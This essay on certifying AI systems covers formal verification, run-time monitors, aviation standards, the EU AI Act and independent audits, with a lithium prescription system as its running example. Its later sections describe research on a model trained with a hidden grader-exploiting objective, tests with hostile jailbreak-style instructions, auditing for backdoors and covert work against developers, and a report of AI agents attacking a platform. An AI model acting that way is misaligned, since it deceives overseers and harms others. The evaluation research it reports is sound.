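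Researchers have instead tried to prove things about how a model behaves on inputs close to a given one. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that small changes to these numbers would not change the next token predicted by GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They succeeded for 45 of 50 texts when they considered only the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of 50 when they considered the whole vocabulary.

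The variations were at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The neighbourhood of each text therefore contained no other text, and the result doesn't show what GPT-2 would do if someone changed a word. It is also not a strict proof, because Zhang and colleagues estimated one error term by sampling and doubled it for safety. Larger models take much longer to check. A related check on a single layer took about 22 seconds per text on GPT-2 and 2,700 seconds on a version with three times as many parameters.

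Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether interpretations survive real changes of wording. They built sets that contain the synonyms of each word. Verifiers can't yet follow such a set through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff worked on one layer at a time. Researchers often identify a model's internal features using a simpler network that imitates part of it. For one layer of GPT-2, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features would stay in the top 20, even after they retrained the simpler network to make it more faithful.

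When a verifier fails to prove that synonyms leave GPT-2's predictions unchanged, the cause may largely be GPT-2 itself. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next token in 21% of cases, and no verifier can prove a property that the model doesn't have.

A more practical approach considers every response the model might give to a single prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a branch-and-bound program that does this for models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. It explores the most likely responses first and keeps a running total of their probabilities. Suppose the acceptable responses found so far add up to 70% and the unacceptable ones to 5%. The other 25% is unchecked, so the chance of an acceptable response must be between 70% and 95%. Checking more responses narrows the range.

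BEAVER has been most useful for exposing faults. With the same budget, it identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues also wrapped requests in hostile instructions drawn at random from a large set. They concluded with 95% confidence that, for every model and task they tried, at least 42% of the set was risky. That conclusion is a statistical inference from the sample, so it holds only for hostile instructions like those in the set.

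If the prescription system had to answer with the single token "renew" or "refer", a certifier would not need BEAVER, because one run of the model would give the exact probability of each answer for a given patient. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the number of possible texts grows again.

### Properties that nobody can write down

BEAVER needs a program that decides whether a response is acceptable. The program might search for a leaked email address, scan code for known security flaws, or query another language model. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification", so their guarantees are relative to whichever program the user picks. BEAVER's bounds don't account for any kind of harm that the program fails to detect.

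This limit matters more than computing power for most professional work. ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and engineers can state in those terms what the advice should be. Nobody has an agreed formula for "safe advice" or "correct diagnosis". Two good doctors may disagree about whether a tired patient on lithium needs an appointment, and neither could list every message that should lead to one.

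Researchers often prove a related property that they can write down. The 2026 competition included two small networks that sort sentences for chatbots, one of them trained on medical questions. The problem-setters took a sentence, generated rephrasings, converted them all to lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing those points. The verifier had to prove that the network gave every point in the box the same label. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and disproved it for the other 662.

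It is hard to say what either figure means for a patient. A counterexample may be a point that doesn't correspond to any sentence a person could write. A proof doesn't cover a rephrasing that falls outside the box, and patients will use phrases the problem-setters didn't think of. The proofs also don't cover the much larger model that turned the sentences into numbers.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend formal methods to AI systems that act in the world. David Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out a programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

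- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For lithium, the world model might describe how the drug builds up in people with different kidney function, and how often they skip tablets. The specification might be that fewer than one in a million renewals leads to a toxic level. This proof would be much better than one about fields in a record, because it would concern patients.

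Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. He argues that nobody has a model of the human body complete enough to prove that a treatment is harmless, or could measure a patient precisely enough to use one. A supporter of formal verification can answer that the model need not be complete. Bridge engineers don't model every molecule of steel. They assume the steel is weaker than it probably is, and a cautious model of lithium could likewise assume that the kidneys clear the drug slowly.

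That answer works where scientists understand the mechanism and can say which errors are on the safe side, as pharmacologists can for lithium levels. It works badly for an AI system that might mislead people or help someone build a weapon, because no one has even a rough equation for how people respond to arguments.

Progress since 2024 has been uneven. ARIA, a British government research agency, gave Dalrymple £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI, which set out to build a "gatekeeper" that would check other AI systems against world models. The competition includes a small example of this approach. In one set of problems, a small network approximates the physics of a drone flying in two dimensions, and the verifier has to prove that the drone's controller keeps it stable. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems, proving stability in 68. These proofs apply to the network that imitates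 the drone, so someone still has to show that a real drone behaves the same way.

Verifiers now take less work to build. Two researchers had Anthropic's Claude write Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, over two months. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers listed no wrong answers for it. This counts against Dickson's doubt that AI would help with formal methods in time to matter. Dickson's main objection still stands, because faster proofs do not make the world model more accurate.

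### Run-time monitors

Engineers have long added simple run-time monitors that can override components they cannot prove safe. Lui Sha describes the classic design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A sophisticated controller flies the aircraft most of the time, and a simpler one that engineers understand thoroughly takes over if the aircraft nears the edge of the conditions from which it could still recover. The Boeing 777 carried new flight-control software for normal use and a backup based on the software of the older 747.

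The complex component can even be a person, whose behavior nobody has to verify. American F-16 fighters have a system that predicts the aircraft's path. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness.

For the prescription system, the monitor could be a few lines of ordinary code. It lets a renewal through if the drug is not lithium, or if the record has a lithium test dated within the past six months. Otherwise it sends the patient to a clinician. A short proof by cases shows that no lithium renewal gets through with a missing or old test date. The proof holds for every possible record, and it still holds if the company replaces the model with one a thousand times larger.

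A monitor like this is the best evidence available for the lithium rule, but it depends on the drug names and test dates it uses. If the record says "Priadel", a brand of lithium, and the code searches only for the word "lithium", the renewal goes through unchecked. The monitor would also accept the date of a test that a doctor ordered but the patient never took, because of the record-software fault described earlier. The proof is still correct in both cases, so the certifier has to check the drug list and the source of each date separately. This is tedious but far easier than checking a language model.

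A monitor also needs a safe fallback when it intervenes. The prescription system can refer the patient to a clinician, but a referral can cause harm. If the monitor wrongly blocked 2% of 50,000 renewals a month, 1,000 patients would have to wait for a clinician, and some would run out of medicine. A safe fallback is harder to provide on an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air to wait for advice.

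Simple monitors cannot detect some dangers. For example, no short program can reliably tell from a patient's own words that she has early lithium poisoning. A company could use a second language model to watch for it, which might well catch some cases. But the second model would lack the simplicity that made the proof possible, so the certifier would have to estimate its failure rate from tests, as with the first model.

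### A chain that ends in logic

Landgrebe would build the fixed rules into the system itself. In his example, a chatbot for an electricity company, learned components translate a customer's sentence into logical formulas. A theorem prover, a program that draws exact logical conclusions, compares the formulas with a prepared list of customer requests. A rules engine then carries out the matching request, or passes the sentence to a person if nothing matches.

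He writes that even if some earlier steps are statistical, the result will be "deterministic, testable, and reliable". The last two steps are easier to inspect than a network, as his own example shows. To recognise a customer who wants to revoke a contract, he lists words that count as revocation, including "suspension". A customer who asks for a suspension while she is abroad for the summer could therefore lose her contract, even though the theorem prover worked correctly. A reviewer can find this mistake by reading the list and correct it by deleting one word, which nobody can do with a network's parameters.

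Mistakes in the translation are much harder to find. If a customer writes "I am not asking you to revoke my contract" and the translation drops the "not", the theorem prover will reach the wrong conclusion by valid steps. Landgrebe accepts that the guarantee holds only "so long as the translations" are correct. He notes that the translation stage also contains fixed rules, but rules about grammar and synonyms do not determine what a customer means. He does not report measurements of how often the translation is right, so he has not yet shown the most important part of his case for certification.

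Sending unmatched sentences to a person catches only some of the errors. Suppose the system mistranslates 200 of 10,000 messages. If 150 of those translations match nothing, staff will deal with them. The other 50 match the wrong request, and the system acts on them. The certifier needs to know how many errors are of this second kind. A proof can't establish that number, because proving the translation correct would require a formal specification of what every sentence means, and that specification is missing.

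The design does narrow the question the certifier has to answer. People can more easily agree on whether "my hands shake and I've had the runs since Tuesday" reports a tremor and diarrhoea than on whether a whole conversation was safe. A certifier could have staff mark several thousand translations, and separately test the rule that sends lithium patients with those symptoms to a clinician. The company could also show patients the translation as a list of symptoms and ask them to confirm it before the rules apply. That would catch errors such as reading "the runs" as exercise. This check would be less dependable with the patients at greatest risk, because lithium poisoning can cause confusion.

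## Technical standards and documented development

No one can define a safe prescription with a formula, and some failures are too rare to measure. Aviation authorities have long had the same difficulty with ordinary software, so they examine how the manufacturer developed it. The manufacturer must keep records that let an inspector check each step.

### How aviation certifies ordinary software

Most airliner software follows DO-178C, a standard published by RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. Before applying it, engineers carry out a hazard analysis, listing what each aircraft function does, how it could fail, and what would happen to the people on board. The severity of the effect sets the software's assurance level.

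| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Limit per flight hour | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One in a billion | 71 | Every condition in every decision, on its own |
| Hazardous | B | One in 10 million | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| Major | C | One in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| Minor | D | One in 1,000 | 26 | No set share of the code |

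The limits apply to the aircraft's functions. DO-178C doesn't require anyone to measure how often the software fails, because for Level A that would take the impossible amount of testing described earlier. Instead, the standard requires more checks at higher levels, and requires that more of them be done by people who didn't do the original work.

DO-178C also requires traceability from requirements to code, tests and results, and Durand and colleagues point out that the links must work in both directions. An inspector can then start from a line of code, check which requirement it serves, and identify code that serves none.

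An example shows why the last column of the table matters. Suppose the prescription system contains the rule "if the drug is lithium and the last test is over six months old, refer the patient", but a programmer has typed "or" instead of "and". Two test cases would satisfy Level B: a lithium patient with an old test and an aspirin patient with a recent one. The faulty code gets both right. Level A also requires testers to show that the drug and the date can each change the result on their own. For the correct rule, that takes three test cases: a lithium patient with an old test, a lithium patient with a recent one, and an aspirin patient with an old one. The faulty code would wrongly refer the last two patients.

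### When the requirement is wrong

All these checks compare the code with its requirements, so they help little if the requirements are dangerous. The best-known case is Boeing's 737 MAX, which had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, it responded to false readings as Boeing had specified, repeatedly pushing down the noses of two airliners, and 346 people died in the crashes.

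Boeing's mistake was in the hazard analysis, which rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had simulated the activation but not the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the sensor's false readings also set off several other alarms, which the pilots had to make sense of all at once.

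The lithium rule could have a similar fault. British guidance recommends a blood test every six months for most established patients, but every three months for older people and those at risk of kidney trouble. A system that followed the six-month rule perfectly would renew lithium for a 75-year-old whose last blood test was five months ago. The records would be complete and the system would pass every test, so someone who knows about lithium has to challenge the rule itself.

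### Where the trace breaks

An inspector can trace a requirement to the program that runs a neural network, but that program may be nearly the same whether the network detects runways or analyzes X-rays. What the network does depends on its parameters, which are learned from training examples. Durand and colleagues note that a network may have millions of parameters and that different ones matter for different inputs. Nobody can therefore say which parameters implement the lithium rule, or which serve no requirement.

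Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise no longer helps either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the units in a network to some degree. A single test can therefore reach 100% coverage, whereas the two-condition lithium rule needed three tests.

Often there are no detailed requirements to trace. A company can require its system to "refer patients with signs of lithium poisoning", but the training examples determine what counts as a sign. Durand and colleagues conclude that the trace has to run through the data. Training examples that include no patient who describes a tremor as "the shakes" are equivalent to code with a missing line.

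### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its replacement "learning assurance". In its March 2024 guidance, EASA defines this as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must also meet its requirements and cope with data it has not seen.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down one side from the whole aircraft to the code, then up the other side as they test the code, the component and the aircraft. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean added a second V for learning, which makes a W. For the prescription system, the steps would run roughly as follows.

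1. The company defines the operating domain and says what data it needs to cover it.
2. It collects and labels patient records, divides them into separate sets for training, tuning and testing, and checks them against the data requirements.
3. It trains the model and records the settings.
4. It tests the model on records kept out of training, and estimates how much worse it might do on new patients.
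5. It converts the model to run on the clinic's computers and checks that the conversion has not changed its behaviour.
6. It tests the whole system against the original requirements.

The second step can be the hardest. Suppose the company decides that it needs records from 300 patients who take lithium and have poor kidney function. If 1% of requests are for lithium and 5% of those come from patients with poor kidney function, 100,000 random records will contain only about 50. The company then has to search for more or exclude these patients from the operating domain.

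EASA has also worked out which steps a company must repeat after a change. If a system approved for one airport moves to another, the company needs data that reflect the new conditions and must verify the model again. If the system only moves to a new computer, the data and training evidence remain valid, and the company repeats the work of converting and integrating the model.

EASA says it does not yet have accepted methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It will therefore initially accept learned components only at Level C or below, and only at Level D if they learned from unlabelled data. This rules out any learned component whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

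### Guidance, drafts and a disagreement

The 2024 guidance is not binding, though EASA can use it in individual certification projects. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications, partly to bring aviation into line with the AI Act. A second proposal was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA (2026) published a draft third edition of the guidance in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present.

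The industry's own standard is late. SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only Levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

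They also report that the FAA objects to the draft for concentrating too much on how developers work and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants companies to set requirements for properties such as a model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, then show that the deployed system meets them. I think the FAA is right that evidence about the finished model should come first, because a company could document all six steps and still produce a poor model, which only tests of that model would reveal. But the records help show whether the tests can be trusted.

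The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, on how to show that one small network meets the rules. The network recommends a cruising altitude, the pilot decides, and the function is only Level D. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers could presumably check its answers against that algorithm's, but no such algorithm exists for judging whether a tired patient on lithium needs an appointment.

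### What EASA asks for on explainability

EASA calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess". It uses the term to mean the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need detail about the model, while pilots and air traffic controllers need information they can use as they work.

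EASA sets nine objectives to serve the engineers, certifiers and investigators. Three require the company to work out who needs explanations, what they need, and which methods will provide it. The other six require the system to report a confidence level, check that its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits, and record enough data for someone to reconstruct what happened. None of these six requires insight into the model's reasoning. The prescription system, for example, could meet one by flagging a 97-year-old when its operating domain stops at 90.

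EASA mentions heatmaps only as an example of a possible method for systems that analyse images. Some heatmaps failed Adebayo's test, so a certifier should ask for evidence that the chosen method reflects what the network has learned. EASA also accepts that a company may not be able to explain fully how its system works, and in that case expects other measures to reduce the remaining risk. EASA therefore asks for more than Durand and colleagues think necessary, but not for a full causal account.

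### Safety cases

A company can also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the drafters of the new aviation standard drew on two documents that apply safety cases to autonomous systems, AMLAS from the University of York and the American standard UL 4600.

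The main claim for the prescription system might be that it makes fewer than one harmful renewal in 10,000 requests. The company would support this with smaller claims: the test patients resemble future patients, the reviewers notice harmful renewals, the monitor blocks lithium without a recent test, and the test dates in the records are real. This structure shows how the pieces of evidence depend on one another. For example, the proof about the monitor gives little assurance if the test dates are false.

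Long arguments can be weaker than they look. If the main claim depends on ten independent smaller claims, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Real claims are rarely independent, so the true figure could be quite different. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments. They showed that the methods can give implausible answers and found little evidence that any could be trusted.

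Safety cases also tempt people to look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry into the accident, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had "missed the key dangers". Many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards marked "open".

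Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that safety assessors should try to show that a system is unsafe. A certifier could pay a second team to challenge the company's safety case and reward the team for each claim it disproves.

### The TÜV Austria catalogue

The audit catalogue that Winter and colleagues published in 2021 turns good practice into questions for an outside auditor. It covers secure software development, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics. It originally applied only to supervised learning in low-risk uses.

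Its most useful part may be its coverage of mistakes that make a bad model look good. One can occur when developers copy records of rare cases so that the model trains on them more often. Suppose the company has 100 records of lithium poisoning, copies each one ten times, shuffles the copies, and sets aside a fifth of them for testing. Almost every poisoned patient in the test set will then also be in the training set, so the model can score well by memorizing them, and an auditor who read only the final score would not notice. The company should have separated the patients first and copied only the training records.

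*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (2025), by Kajetan Schweighofer and colleagues, presents a later version of the catalogue. It groups the questions under secure software, functional requirements, and ethics and privacy, and translates the AI Act's general duties into criteria that auditors can test. The company must define its application domain statistically, set minimum performance according to the risk, and test on independently drawn data. This moves the catalogue closer to the FAA's position, because good paperwork cannot make up for a failed test. Schweighofer and colleagues report that their audits still turned up leaked test data, vague domains and a lack of checks for changing conditions. Auditors can therefore find faults by using the catalogue, but these results don't measure how often certified systems fail later.

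### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues wrote *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) when the AI Act was still a draft. They expected that most companies would be able to assess their own high-risk systems, and the final law largely allows this.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring and education | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
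| Biometric uses, such as recognising faces at a distance | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | The outside body that product law already requires | 2 August 2028 |

A provider that assesses its own system checks its quality management, technical documentation and development process against the Act, then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. No outsider has to examine the system first, so the mark on a hiring program reflects only the company's own claim that it complies. The prescription system would probably count as a medical device in the EU, and software that guides treatment usually needs assessment by a notified body. Aircraft come under separate aviation rules, which have to take the Act's requirements into account.

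The dates in the table are new. The duties for the Act's own list were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms both new dates in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the necessary standards. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the Act, but only once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. At the end of 2025 there were no harmonised standards for high-risk AI. The standards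 bodies were drafting them on subjects such as risk management, data quality and cybersecurity, and a draft on quality management, prEN 18286, had gone out for public comment that October.

Systems put on the market before the deadline are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the 2026 amendments clarify who benefits from this grace period. Selling one unit before the deadline appears to be enough to protect later units of the same model. A company could keep selling copies of an old hiring program that nobody has assessed under the Act, and might put off improving it to keep the exemption.

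### A certified company and a certified product

Many AI companies advertise a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers an organisation's management system for AI and requires a policy, named people in charge, a process for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits, and a routine for correcting problems. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025.

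The standard does not set a pass mark for any product. Suppose two companies sell prescription systems. One aims for at most one harmful renewal in 10,000 requests and the other accepts one in 500. Both assess their risks, measure their results, report them to managers and correct departures from the plan. Both could obtain the certificate, although the second company's product may harm 20 times as many patients. A clinic that wants to know how often the system makes mistakes needs test results for the version it will install.

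The certificate is still useful as evidence of things a product test cannot show, such as whether anyone will read a clinic's complaint or withdraw a faulty version. It would not satisfy the AI Act by itself, because ISO/IEC 42001 is largely about risks as the organisation sees them, while the Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and rights. This is one reason European standards bodies are writing their own quality management standard.

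### Do standards reduce failures?

Aviation offers the most encouraging evidence. Airliners depend on millions of lines of code, and fatal accidents are very rare. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wrote in *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software* (2011) that the approach had worked well. But makers of large airliners all follow much the same standards, so there is no comparison group. Backup systems, trained pilots and thorough accident investigations also keep passengers safe, so it is hard to tell how much DO-178C adds.

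Studies of particular steps give mixed results. In 2000 Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson applied Level A coverage to the software of a small satellite, and the extra tests found important errors that ordinary functional tests had missed. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report for the US National Academies, describes an analysis of a military transport aircraft's software after certification. The analysts found no clear difference in safety-related faults between Level A and Level B code. This finding gives little support for Level A's extra requirements, but the two levels share most of their objectives, so it is also little evidence of how either compares with following no standard.

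Requirements are a weak point even in careful projects. Robyn Lutz examined 387 errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft software. She reported in 1993 that few were coding mistakes inside a single module, and that misunderstood requirements were a major source of the safety-related errors. DO-178C is good at ensuring that code meets its requirements, but the 737 MAX suggests that the more dangerous mistakes may occur earlier, when the requirements are set.

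The best evidence on management systems comes from workplace safety. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied American workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%, after allowing for the fact that safer workplaces were more likely to seek it. David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) studied Californian companies certified under ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. They found that these companies grew faster and survived longer than similar ones, but found no evidence that their injury costs fell.

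A management system may mostly improve what it requires managers to measure, which would explain the difference between these results. OHSAS 18001 is about injuries and ISO 9001 about satisfying customers. If the same is true of AI, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 will help patients most when the company has chosen to measure harmful renewals.

Nobody has yet been able to run a similar study of learning assurance because its main standard is unfinished. A regulator could prepare for such a study now by requiring every company that sells a prescription system to report harmful renewals in the same way, along with the date of each certificate. Researchers could then compare each company's record before and after certification with the records of companies that had not yet applied.

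## Independent audits

A company that counts its own harmful renewals may miss some, and it has an incentive not to look closely. In an independent audit, someone outside the company does the counting. The auditor sets a question and the criteria for answering it, gets access, tests or inspects, reports the result, and later checks whether the company has corrected the faults.

An auditor of the prescription system might check whether version 3 made fewer than one harmful renewal per 10,000 requests in September. She should define "harmful" before seeing any results and draw her own sample. Suppose 20 of September's 50,000 renewals were harmful, staff later corrected 16 of those, and the company leaves all corrected renewals out of the file it gives her. She could read every record in the file, find only four harmful renewals, and pass a system whose true rate is four times the limit. To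 catch the omission, she would have to compare the file with a count from another source, such as the pharmacy.

### Outputs, internals and records

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. The table applies the main ones to the prescription system.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What she could do |
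|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | Her own requests and the system's answers | Submit thousands of invented patients and count the bad renewals |
| Internals ("white-box") | Parameters, internal calculations, the ability to train the model further | Calculate which small change to a record would turn a refusal into a renewal |
| Records ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, documents, the company's own test results | Check whether the test patients were also in the training data |

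Casper and colleagues think a rigorous audit needs more than outputs, partly because ordinary test sets tend to miss backdoors. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't study a model separately from the filters around it. If the lithium monitor blocks every bad renewal, the auditor can't tell that the model approved half of them, and a clinic may install the model without the monitor. A company that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

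An auditor with access to a model's internals can search for faults much faster than by trial and error. She can also train a copy of the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability the developer suppressed comes back. Three of the 21 researchers worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for AI companies and would benefit from deeper access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) emphasises the advantages of testing outputs. Auditors can query an AI system as often as they like, the method works for any design, and the results come from the system people will use. The paper describes being able to query the system as the minimum access for an informative audit, and leaves open when auditors need more. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A random sample of outputs is the right evidence for a failure rate, even when auditors can see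 more than outputs, but they need the internals and records to find faults that a sample would miss.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested how much auditors' access to a model matters. They trained a model to exploit supposed errors in how graders score answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its parameters and training data found the hidden objective within three days. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it.

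This result supports Casper and colleagues, but it comes from one model and four teams. The successful teams had both internals and records, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped. The training documents also described the supposed errors, so the teams could find those descriptions by searching the text. A bad behavior that a model learned by accident might not be described in any document.

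Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access to their models could lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it, or having them work in a secure room on the company's premises.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires independent bias audits of software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. The audit must take place within the year before the software is used, and the employer must publish a summary of it and notify candidates.

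The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. If the software selects 20% of men and 12% of women, the ratio for women is 12 divided by 20, or 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The audit also doesn't test whether the software picks people who are good at the job.

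For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may still have been complying with the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer who says that a recruiter makes the real decision need not publish anything, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer who publishes nothing has made that judgment or is ignoring the law.

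The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mostly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Complaining was also difficult. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The department had checked 32 companies itself and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

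Even a good audit might have changed little. Employers choose and pay the auditors, the auditors examine only a few ratios, and the one body that can impose a fine hardly investigated. Job applicants have the strongest reason to complain, but most cannot know that software rejected them.

### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with European approval. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company and notified body under EU law, had approved PIP's design and quality system. PIP paid for the inspections. For years, PIP filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women received PIP implants.

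TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, so staff could hide the wrong silicone before the inspectors arrived. It never tested an implant or read the company's business records. The French medicines regulator uncovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures.

Fairly simple checks could have exposed the fraud earlier. If half the implants contained the wrong gel, a laboratory that tested five at random would have had a 97% chance of picking at least one with the wrong gel. PIP's purchase records would have shown that it was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

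But the law did not clearly require these checks. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. EU rules now require notified bodies to visit makers of such devices unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

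An AI company could commit the same fraud more easily, because it would have no physical materials to hide. It could show the auditor one model and run a cheaper one in the clinics. The auditor could check for a switch by picking clinics at random and comparing the hash of the model installed there with the hash of the one she audited. If the model runs on the company's servers, she could send test files through a clinic's ordinary connection, so that the company cannot tell them from real patients' files. A management-system certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would not rule out such a switch.

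### Who pays the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues measured the effect of this in an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the actual pollution was above it.

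For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. They also had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements, and later paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a good report. Since the researchers changed the payment, the assignment and the checking together, the experiment cannot show which change had the largest effect.

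In September 2026, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company, and each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, though Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better but does not yet exist. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic both as a paid evaluator and as a customer.

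### Auditors inside AI companies

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an embedded evaluator as someone who works inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. This lets them observe how a model develops during training and talk directly to staff, which an auditor who receives only the finished model cannot do.

In October, Anthropic gave this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have expertise and hold no equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions.

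Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" too, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

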